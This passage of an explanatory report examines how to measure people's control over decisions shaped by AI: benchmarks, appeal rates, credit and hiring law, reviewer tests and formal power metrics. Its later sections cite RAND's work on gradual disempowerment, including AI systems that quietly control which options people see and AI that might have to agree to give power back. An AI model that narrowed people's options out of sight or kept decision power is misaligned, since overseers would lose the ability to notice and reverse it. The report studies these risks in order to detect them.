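Neither Wheeler and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues collected logs, so their surveys measure only what people prefer. The companies that run agents hold most of the evidence about what happens in practice.

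### Benchmarks score the system

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for AI models. Two recent benchmarks cover topics related to people's control over decisions, but their scores don't measure that control.

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests AI assistants for six kinds of behaviour that support a user's agency: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. One AI model writes the users' messages, and another grades the replies.

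The broader *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) assembles 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, on subjects that include health, finance, careers and the sense of agency. An AI model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and an AI judge decides whether a helpful behaviour was present or a harmful one absent. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. Human experts reviewed a sample, and the majority agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.667, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

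Both benchmarks use simulated users, so no real person's decision is at stake. They can show that a model tends to tell people what to do, but the effect of that advice depends on the user. A patient may follow it, or may take it to her doctor and then decide for herself. A model might also leave every important decision to the user, as HumanAgencyBench rewards, but someone who is frightened and short of time might keep asking until the model tells them what to do.

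Good behaviour also depends on what the user wants. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as harmful to complete a student's task without teaching her anything, which is sensible for homework. Ana's savings agent would fail by the same standard because it does the work for her and explains very little, but she chose it for that reason. A benchmark can account for her choice only if its designers write different tests for people who want to learn and people who want to delegate.

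A considerable advantage of benchmarks is that developers can run them before anyone uses a model. Their scores could serve as an early warning if researchers showed that they predict what happens to people, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluators must ultimately relate model behaviour to validated human outcomes. To test this, researchers could randomly assign several hundred people who are choosing a savings plan to one of two models with very different scores, and include a few errors in the advice. If people with the higher-scoring model were no better at spotting the errors, and no more likely to stand by their plan a month later, the benchmark would be a poor predictor of whether people retain control.

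## Decisions institutions make about people with AI

A rejected job applicant has no AI advice to weigh or agent to instruct, but she may still have some control if she can find out how the employer reached its decision, get it changed, or go elsewhere. Laws in Europe and the United States give many people rights to do some of these things. Far less is known about how often people use those rights and whether doing so helps them.

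### Six steps, from notice to a real alternative

When an employer uses AI to reject a job applicant, the applicant's control over the decision depends on whether they are told AI was used, get reasons they can act on, can correct their data, can have a person review the decision, can appeal it, and have a real alternative. Researchers can test each of these conditions.

Notice means that applicants know when software played a part in a decision. Researchers can test this by asking applicants whether software was involved and comparing their answers with the employer's records. The test should include applicants whom no software scored, because otherwise someone who blames a computer for every rejection would pass. Many people would probably fail. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* cites a survey of more than 4,000 American adults, two-thirds of whom didn't realize that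 AI was already making financial decisions about them.

A reason is usable if Ana can act on it. If she is told "the software found no driving licence in your application", she can check whether she left it out or the software missed it. "We have chosen other candidates" gives her nothing to check. Researchers can ask her what would have changed the result, then rerun the software with that change. If her score is still too low, the reason was false or incomplete. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* describes British call centres where software analyses workers' conversations with customers. Some workers saw their performance scores drop without explanation and didn't know how to raise them. According to union representatives, such scores can affect the variable part of their pay by up to 40%.

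Even a clear reason for a decision doesn't help much if it rests on a mistake that nobody will fix. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, discusses Catherine Taylor, an American job applicant whom a data broker confused with another woman of the same name who had faced a criminal charge. Correcting one company's file wouldn't have been enough if other companies had copied the mistake. Researchers could follow volunteers who have found real errors in their records, and measure how long each correction takes and whether it reaches the score and any companies that bought the data.

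Human review requires someone who reads the file, understands what the software did and has the authority to change the result. An employer's assurance that a recruiter reviews every application is weak evidence that this happens. Researchers can learn more by planting errors in the software's output and checking whether reviewers correct them.

An appeal goes to someone who didn't make the original decision. Timing matters too, because a successful appeal may be worthless to a rejected applicant once the employer has filled the job. Researchers can measure what share of people who start an appeal get a ruling in time for it to help them.

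Ana may not need to contest the decision if another employer would consider her. But if ten employers use the same screening software, applying to all of them may give her little more than one chance. Researchers can test this by sending the same invented application to several employers and measuring how often their decisions differ. If a rejection from one nearly always means a rejection from the rest, she has no real alternative.

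People don't have to pass these tests in order. A borrower can get a good explanation without learning that the lender used AI, and she can switch lenders without any explanation.

### Denied care and the few who appeal

Some of the most detailed figures on contested decisions come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional, government-run Medicare. In 2024, its plans covered 33 million people, mostly older Americans. For many expensive services, the insurer pays only if it has approved the treatment in advance, a process called prior authorization.

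*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, covers all the insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer data from the six largest.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers covered | All | The six largest, with 69% of members |
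| Requests denied | 7.7%, including partial denials | 12% of standard requests, 10% of urgent ones |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Appealed denials reversed | 80.7%, including partial reversals | 67% of standard requests |
| How KFF averaged the insurers | By number of requests | By number of members |

The denial rate may not have risen as much as the table suggests. Insurers that get fewer requests per member tend to deny a larger share of them, so averaging by members produces a higher rate. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal numbers of members, averaging by members would give

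(12.8 + 4.2) ÷ 2 = 8.5%,

while averaging by requests would give

(1 × 12.8 + 3 × 4.2) ÷ 4 = 6.35%.

The 2024 data include the number of appeals, so they show how many denials appeals changed. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, and insurers reversed about 380,000. Appeals therefore changed

0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

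of all denials.

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only the 11.5% of denials that people appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. We don't know what share of all denials insurers would have reversed on appeal. It could be anywhere from 9.3%, if they would have upheld every denial that nobody appealed, to 97.8%, if they would have reversed them all.

Appealed denials are a selected sample. Doctors have more reason to appeal when the evidence is strong or the treatment is expensive. KFF notes that some appeals may succeed because the doctor adds a document missing from the original request. In that case, the insurer may have been right to deny the request based on the information it had.

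Selection doesn't fully explain reversal rates. If patients who rarely appealed were bringing only their strongest cases, insurers with few appeals should reverse the largest share of them. Patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials in 2024, and Kaiser reversed 51% of those. They appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS, which reversed more than 90%, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six year high*. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, but the contrast suggests that insurers' practices also affect reversal rates.

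Independent review may also affect how carefully insurers consider appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Plans in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and in the marketplaces for individual insurance have no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for marketplace plans. The health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that insurers may examine appeals more closely when an outsider will check their work. But the three groups of plans cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

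Few appeals could mean that most patients accept the decision. A patient may be content with another treatment that her insurer covers, or may come to agree that she didn't need the first one. But other patients may not appeal because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or have a doctor with no time for the paperwork. Insurers have had to give specific reasons for denials since January 2026, which may help patients who didn't know what to challenge.

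An experiment could distinguish patients who accept a denial from those who are unable to appeal it. Researchers would offer free help with an appeal to a random half of patients who are denied. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | No help | Free help |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 115 | 400 |
| Reversals | 93 | 240 |

The offer produced 285 more appeals, so many patients who would otherwise have stayed silent had not simply accepted the decision. It also produced 147 more reversals. The success rate of the extra appeals was

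147 ÷ 285 = 52%,

well below the 81% for patients who appealed without help, but high enough to show that many people had given up on a winnable case.

None of KFF's figures isolates the effect of AI, because insurers don't have to report whether a person, ordinary rule-based software or an AI model handled a request. The median response to a standard request took about a day in 2025. KFF thinks AI and other technology probably explain part of this speed, but quick answers include approvals as well as denials. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve and deny using technology such as AI. Even then, researchers would still need a baseline, because a low denial rate for AI might only mean that insurers used it on easier cases.

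### Who has to explain a credit score

In lending, the company that calculates a person's credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it wouldn't disclose how it weighted the information about her. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

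The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise borrowers would have had little protection, because the credit bureau wouldn't have had to explain the score and the lender wouldn't have been able to explain it. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, for instance because the person has explicitly consented, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

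The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Researchers could measure how often lenders depart from the score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants who score below a certain level and accepts 950 of 1,000 who score above it. Its staff may read every file, but the score predicts nearly all their decisions. This wouldn't prove that the score caused those decisions, since staff might have reached the same conclusions from the same facts.

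In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. These federal notices don't have to mention AI, so an applicant may receive reasons and a way to correct her data but never learn that a model was involved. If the stated reason is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested," researchers could test it by rerunning the model with a higher income.

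A refusal letter also can't show a borrower whether the lender's model treats people like her worse than others. American law has long addressed such patterns through disparate-impact liability, which can hold a lender responsible for a policy that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. According to Consumer Reports, this liability ended in federal enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on July 21, 2026, though it survives in housing law and in a growing number of states.

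The consumer group Consumer Reports, which tests products, published a standard for AI in consumer finance in 2026. The standard has nine principles, each with criteria and evaluation procedures. The transparency principle requires that people can understand decisions about them and that someone is responsible when those decisions are wrong. Another covers agency and control, including when AI acts for the customer. The most unusual is a "duty of vigor", under which a product should help customers see and use their legal rights instead of presenting a refusal as final.

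These principles go further than the checks banks already run on their models. As Consumer Reports points out, a bank can validate and fully document a model designed to extract as much money as possible from customers. But the standard is voluntary, and Consumer Reports was still inviting companies to test it. The companies that treat customers worst have the least reason to accept, so early results would probably make the industry look better than it is.

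### Hiring audits and human reviewers

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers that use certain tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

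A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A measure that treats a lack of official violations as proof of compliance can also greatly overstate compliance. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

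Even a published audit would give Ana little control. The audits compare how tools treat candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the law doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider her rejection. A recruiter's review would help her only if the recruiter exercised independent judgment.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a University of Washington experiment in which more than 500 people selected the best candidates for one of 16 occupations. Depending on the scenario, they saw either no AI recommendations or recommendations from one of three simulated systems. One system favoured candidates whose race matched common stereotypes about who does which job, and another favoured candidates whose race went against those stereotypes. The third chose at random among equally qualified candidates.

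Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. The AI shifted their choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Since the shift was as large when the AI contradicted stereotypes as when it matched them, participants' own prejudices can't be the main explanation.

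The even split without AI suggests that participants saw little difference in merit between the two groups of candidates. Some may have used the AI's recommendation to break a tie rather than following it against the evidence. Participants also knew that nobody would lose a real job. The experiment is good reason to doubt that human review removes bias when candidates are similarly qualified, but it doesn't show whether recruiters would overlook an obvious mistake in a file.

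### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Institutions can plant errors to test whether reviewers notice them. Airport security already uses a version of this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners spot them.

To run the test at an employer that screens nurses, researchers could take 60 applications that the software correctly recommended and change the recommendation to "reject: no valid licence", although each file contains a valid licence. They would mix these with 60 applications that the software correctly rejected. Reviewers would know that tests happen during the year but not when. The researchers would restore the right recommendation before any applicant hears the result, or use applications for jobs that the employer has already filled.

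Suppose reviewers object to 15 of the 60 planted errors and to 3 of the 60 correct rejections. They catch

15 ÷ 60 = 25%

of the errors and object wrongly in

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

of the other cases. The second figure is necessary because a reviewer who objected to every rejection would catch all the errors without reading anything. With only 60 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 37%, so a small employer might need to spread the test over several months.

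Reviewers may notice a mistake but lack the authority to correct it. If a manager must approve each change and refuses six of the 15, only nine applicants would get a different result, so the review worked in 15% of cases rather than 25%. The employer can compare the two rates to decide whether reviewers need more time to read or more authority to act.

Planted errors have to be visible in the file for the test to be fair to reviewers. Real errors may be subtler. A model might underrate everyone who took a year off to care for a parent, and each rejection could look reasonable by itself. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual. A high detection rate is therefore only modest evidence that review protects applicants, while a low one is strong evidence that it doesn't.

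The same test would help check what companies claim about their own decisions. In a 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, 90% said people make the decisions and only 2% said they used fully automated systems, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*. A company could truthfully say that people make its decisions even if its managers approved whatever the software recommended.

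### Software that manages people at work

Software may keep making decisions about Ana after an employer hires her. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, set hours, monitor staff or evaluate them. Estimates of how common it is vary with the question asked.

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, uses a 2024 survey of employees. A computer program monitors the performance of 19% of them, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. But the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites the same survey for an estimate that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers. Eurofound's three shares add up to 47%, so they could produce that estimate only if very few employees experienced more than one of these practices. EPRS probably counted a wider range of software. It also cites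 a Eurobarometer estimate of 51.3%.

Counting companies instead of workers gives higher figures. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, 79% of those in the European countries covered had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026). A firm counts even if it uses one tool in one department, so these results don't contradict Eurofound's. Two-thirds of the managers surveyed reported major risks, most often unclear accountability.

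These estimates show how many people might need a way to contest a decision, but they don't measure how many lack one. An employee whose shifts are set by software may be able to swap them freely, or may lose her job for refusing one. In the British call centres, some workers can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored badly, while others find a review hard to get. Social Europe reports that workers feel less negative about the software where they can challenge scores and managers can correct mistakes. However, many managers seem to understand little about how the software works, which limits what their reviews can achieve.

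### The Platform Work Directive at its deadline

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who find work through apps such as Uber rights over how algorithms manage them. These include the rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The directive also bans firing by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

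Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

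The delay matters because a directive binds governments. A courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany has passed a law, although she may have narrower rights under the GDPR. A researcher who gave every EU country a point for the directive would credit all 27 with rights that only four had fully enacted. The count of four will change as more parliaments act, so any score based on it needs to include the date of the count.

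### Having a right and using it

Even a right enacted in law may do little for the people who hold it. Suppose two hypothetical employers each use software to reject 1,000 applicants. Applicants to the first have a legal right to human review. The second has no legal duty to offer review but links to one in every rejection email.

| | Legal right | Voluntary offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
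| Know that they can ask for a review | 300 | 900 |
| Ask for one | 60 | 200 |
| Get the decision changed | 6 | 40 |

The first employer would score higher on an index of legal rights, and the second on an index of use. The second employer's applicants get more decisions changed, but the employer could remove the link at any time. The applicants therefore depend on its goodwill, and Pettit would not count that as freedom.

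The table also leaves out how many applicants had good grounds to complain. Suppose independent experts reread all the applications and find that the first employer wrongly rejected 50 people and the second 400. If every changed decision corrected one of these mistakes, review at the first employer corrected

6 ÷ 50 = 12%

of its mistakes, and review at the second corrected

40 ÷ 400 = 10%.

The second employer has more successful reviews mostly because it makes more mistakes. Low use isn't always a bad sign, because a right to challenge decisions can protect even applicants who never use it. An employer that expects challenges may decide more carefully in the first place. Researchers should therefore publish how many people have the right, how many know about it and how many use it, along with an estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

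### Could people reasonably endorse the system?

A person might pass all six steps and still face a system that nobody should have used on her. Ana could receive a clear explanation that the software marks down applicants with long employment gaps, and a recruiter could confirm on review that it applied the rule correctly. Rubel and colleagues propose the Reasonable Endorsement Test to judge the system itself. Roughly, an institution may subject people to a system only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it.

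The test takes account of four considerations. In Ana's case, they raise the following questions:

- Reliability: does the score predict how well people do the job?
- Responsibility: does it judge her on things she is responsible for, or on a gap in employment that her bad knee caused?
- Stakes: how much does she lose if the score is wrong?
- Relative burden: do the errors fall more heavily on some people, such as disabled applicants?

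Rubel and colleagues discuss the case of Teresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Tennessee whose evaluation depended partly on students' test results in subjects she didn't teach. A teacher could reasonably object to that even if the calculation was accurate and she had every opportunity to check it.

The test has an advantage over satisfaction surveys. It depends on what people could reasonably endorse, so an unfair system can't pass just because they have gotten used to it.

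But a system could pass the test without giving anyone control. Imagine a lender whose model is very accurate and makes loans cheaper for everyone, partly because the lender gives no reasons and hears no appeals. Borrowers might reasonably endorse this, since nearly all of them gain from it, but the few whom the model wrongly refuses could do nothing about it. Rubel and colleagues defend people's claims to information about automated decisions that affect them, and they could also answer that when the stakes are high, nobody could reasonably endorse a system with no way to correct its mistakes. That answer is plausible for a mortgage but less so for a small loan that another lender would offer the same day, and people will disagree about the cases in between.

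Researchers can reveal the disagreement by describing a system to a panel of people who might be subject to it, including its error rates and who bears the errors. They would then ask whether the panel members would accept the system before knowing their own scores. The answers, and the reasons for them, would be evidence about whether the system is justified. Researchers should report this evidence alongside the results of the six steps but not combine the two into one score, because other people's approval of the system doesn't give any control to a borrower who can't appeal.

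## Who determined the outcome, and what AI changed

If a recruiter signs every rejection her software recommends, she formally makes each decision, but the software would have rejected the same applicants without her. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring how much a person or group influences an outcome. None of them alone can show whether AI increased or reduced that influence, because this requires a comparison with the influence people had before AI, or would have without it.

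### The person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure what they call causal responsibility, a person's unique share in determining what happens. Their formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 if both answers are equally common and 0 if the answer is always the same. When software makes a recommendation Y and a person then makes the decision X, her responsibility is

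H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X).

The bottom of the fraction is the uncertainty about her decision before anyone sees the recommendation. The top is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. She scores 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict her decision, and 0 if it always predicts it.

Suppose a recruiter handles 200 applications.

| | She interviews | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends an interview | 90 | 10 |
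| Software recommends rejection | 10 | 90 |

Half the recommendations and half the decisions favour an interview, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. The four cells hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases, which gives a joint entropy H(X, Y) of 1.47. Her responsibility is

(1.47 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0.47.

She overruled the software in only 10% of cases, but the score is much higher than that because even a one-in-ten chance of disagreement leaves a lot of uncertainty about what she will do.

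Now take two recruiters who agree with the software all 200 times. Nora reads each file and reaches her own verdict before she looks at the recommendation. Tom opens no files and clicks "accept". The recommendation predicts both of them perfectly, so both score 0. (A recruiter who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0 too.)

The zero is a defensible description of what happened, since neither Nora nor Tom changed an outcome. But Nora would probably have stopped a bad recommendation and Tom would not have, so they differ in control, which is the ability to change an outcome. Employers can detect this difference by planting errors in the software's recommendations or by having recruiters record a verdict before they see the software's.

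A low score can also be the best result available. Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a simplified weapon system whose operator always has the final word, and assumed that she makes the best possible use of all the information. Her responsibility fell below 20% if the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero if it was three times as good. She kept full authority to overrule the system but rarely had a good reason to. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

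People behave roughly as the formula predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants sorted items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted scores correlated strongly with participants' measured responsibility and with how responsible they felt. The exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were, which raised their responsibility but worsened their results. A rising score could therefore mean that people are making worse decisions.

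The formula needs many decisions to average over. For a single past decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, estimate instead how much of the information behind it came from the person. They work out what she should have believed from the system's information alone, from her own alone, and from both together. Her share is

distance from the system's estimate ÷ (distance from the system's estimate + distance from her own),

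where each distance runs from the combined estimate.

Their numerical example can be illustrated with fraud alerts. One in five of the payments that a bank employee checks is fraudulent. An alert on one payment raises the probability of fraud to 72%, but what she sees in the account, taken alone, points to 1%. Combining the two properly gives about 8%, much closer to her own evidence, and her share is just under 80%. She lets the payment through and it turns out to be fraudulent, but by their measure her decision was still entirely reasonable.

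If both sources give the same probability, the person's share is 0.5, so Nora would get credit for her independent work when she and the software agree. But the calculation assumes that people use their information as well as they can. A recruiter who read the file and then ignored it would also score 0.5, because the formula measures only the information she had.

All of these scores describe the recruiter or the bank employee. Ana, whose application the software marked down, has no more control over her rejection when the recruiter's responsibility is 0.47 than when it is 0.

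### Options, and knowing what they do

Another approach is to ask what someone could achieve from where she stands. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity called POWER as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They wanted to find out whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the definition can describe people too. It imagines many possible goals, finds the best result that someone in a given situation could achieve for each one, and takes the average:

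POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average over goals R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the present situation, and V\* is the total reward from pursuing goal R perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present situation, because a person can't change the situation she is already in. The fraction at the front rescales the result to a single period's reward.

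The informed patient described earlier, whose insurer pays for only one of three suitable treatments, is an example. Suppose each treatment's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independent of the others, and she stays on whichever treatment she picks. Her POWER is then the average value of the best treatment available, which is 1/2 with one treatment, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. When the insurer cuts her options from three to one, her POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 even if the remaining treatment is the one she wants, which is consistent with Sen's view of her case.

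The score depends heavily on which goals are averaged. By the same arithmetic, an investor with forty unrelated funds would score 40/41, or 0.98. If the funds are nearly identical, the best is worth little more than any other, and her score stays near 0.5. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. If the only goal counted is reaching a particular dead end, someone already stuck there gets the highest possible score.

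They respond with a theorem about situations where one person has copies of all another person's useful options, and possibly more. For any set of goals, if we shuffle which outcomes those goals favour in every possible way, the person with more options comes out ahead in at least as many shuffles as she comes out behind. This supports the common-sense idea that more options usually mean more power, but a researcher still has to decide which goals matter to a particular patient.

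*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises a more practical objection. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons, she wouldn't be particularly empowered, but POWER would give her an enormous score because V\* assumes that she always presses the right button. Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, but their main definition relies on it.

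The patient's whole gain from 0.5 to 0.75 depends on her knowing which treatment is best. If she can choose among three treatments but has no idea which suits her, she can only pick at random, and her pick is worth 1/2 on average, the same as if she had one treatment. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about music, that a piano is more empowering than programming sound waves directly, even though programming them can produce any sound.

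Researchers could test real people instead of assuming a perfect chooser. They might give 100 savers a trial version of an investment agent and assign each a different goal, such as never losing more than 10% in a year or having cash ready for a house in March. If 35 of them set up the agent so that it meets their goal, 35% is a fair estimate of the control it offers, however many settings it has.

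### Which groups can settle a decision

Groups make many of the decisions that affect health, money and work. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND, model them with social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

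- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which decisions
- the size of minimal coalitions, or how many members it takes
- the composition of minimal coalitions, including how many members are people and how many are AI systems

They also describe three ways people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options people see.

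For example, a five-person panel at an insurer might decide by majority vote whether to cover a new treatment. The table shows who has the power to get a treatment covered under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people vote | 16 | 10 | 3 | People only |
| Three people vote | 4 | 3 | 2 | People only |
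| Three people and two AI systems vote | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 has people only; 9 include an AI system |
| Five people vote on treatments that an AI system shortlists | 16 | 10 | 4 | All include the AI system |

Cutting the panel to three people lets two of them decide, so control is more concentrated, although no AI system has any. If the panel instead has three people and two AI systems, the counts and sizes are the same as at the start, and only the composition differs. If both systems run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win, while the people can win without them only if all three agree.

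Agenda control is the easiest route to miss. No treatment can be approved unless the AI system lists it, which gives the system a veto, but a record of the votes alone would show five people deciding, as before. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls this kind of control practically invisible, because people don't know about the options that the AI excluded. An auditor could make it visible by showing the panel a random sample of the excluded treatments and asking whether it would have wanted to consider them.

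The metrics describe coalitions and don't divide influence among their members. Douer and Meyer mention an older formula that does. It gives each member a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly in how others vote, that would make her vote decisive. After a 3–2 vote, each member of the majority scores 1. After a 5–0 vote, each member scores 1/3, because two others would have had to switch for her vote to be decisive. The formula applies only to a vote that has already happened, so it can't show how an AI system would affect the panel's decisions in general.

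Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state of erosion in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This is a loss of human control only if AI systems make up the coalition or hold a veto in it. The same description fits a panel that must be unanimous, where only the whole panel can decide, and a business that one person owns and runs. The metric on the coalition's composition therefore matters more than the number of coalitions.

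In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An insurer could test this by running the panel without its AI systems for a week each year.

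RAND suggests watching three trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A fall in overrides is ambiguous, because people should override software less often as it makes fewer mistakes. It would be more worrying if reviewers were also missing more of the errors planted to test them, or had less time for each case.

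### Adoption is not disempowerment

Figures on how many people use AI, and for how much of their work, are much easier to collect than any of these measures, but they don't show whether people have gained or lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers, who wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense if they all used AI to write all their code.

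Suppose AI writes 80% of the code at two companies. At the first, the programmers decide what to build and can read and change any part of the code. At the second, the programmers stopped reading the code a year ago and can no longer explain why the product refuses some customers. Both companies have the same adoption rate, but only the programmers at the second have lost control.

One person can experience both effects. Boudreaux tells RAND he feels his agency has grown because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. But he also writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he'll accept whatever it gives him. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference to a chatbot as disempowering by itself.

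According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, see a priority in research that distinguishes AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also want to find the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical.

The forum post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with users, people's own reports of losing control, and tests of whether they approve AI decisions without checking them. It also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. A saver who can correctly predict how her agent would react to a market crash has better reason to leave it alone than one who can't. A commenter adds that tests with planted errors may miss institutional causes of failure,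 such as employees staying silent about problems they notice because they fear liability.

### Compared with what?

To measure how AI changed people's control over decisions, researchers need a baseline from before it was used. Before employers used screening software, a recruiter could throw away Ana's application after half a minute and give no reason. Suppose a survey finds that only 5% of rejected applicants today have a realistic way to get the decision changed. The survey alone wouldn't show that AI took control away from the other 95%. If the figure was also 5% before the software arrived, AI didn't change it, and if it was 2%, applicants have gained a little. Neither result would make 5% acceptable, so researchers should publish both how much control people have and how much AI changed it.

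AI's effect on people's control is the difference between the control they have now and the control they would have today without AI. Nobody can observe the second directly, but researchers can estimate it from people whom AI didn't affect. Using the control people had before AI as the baseline is simpler but less reliable, because hiring can also change for other reasons, such as a recession that leaves more applicants for each job.

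Suppose two surveys, taken two years apart, measure the share of job applicants who meet a fixed cutoff for control. Between the surveys, some employers start using screening software and others don't.

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to employers that adopted the software | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Applicants to other employers | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

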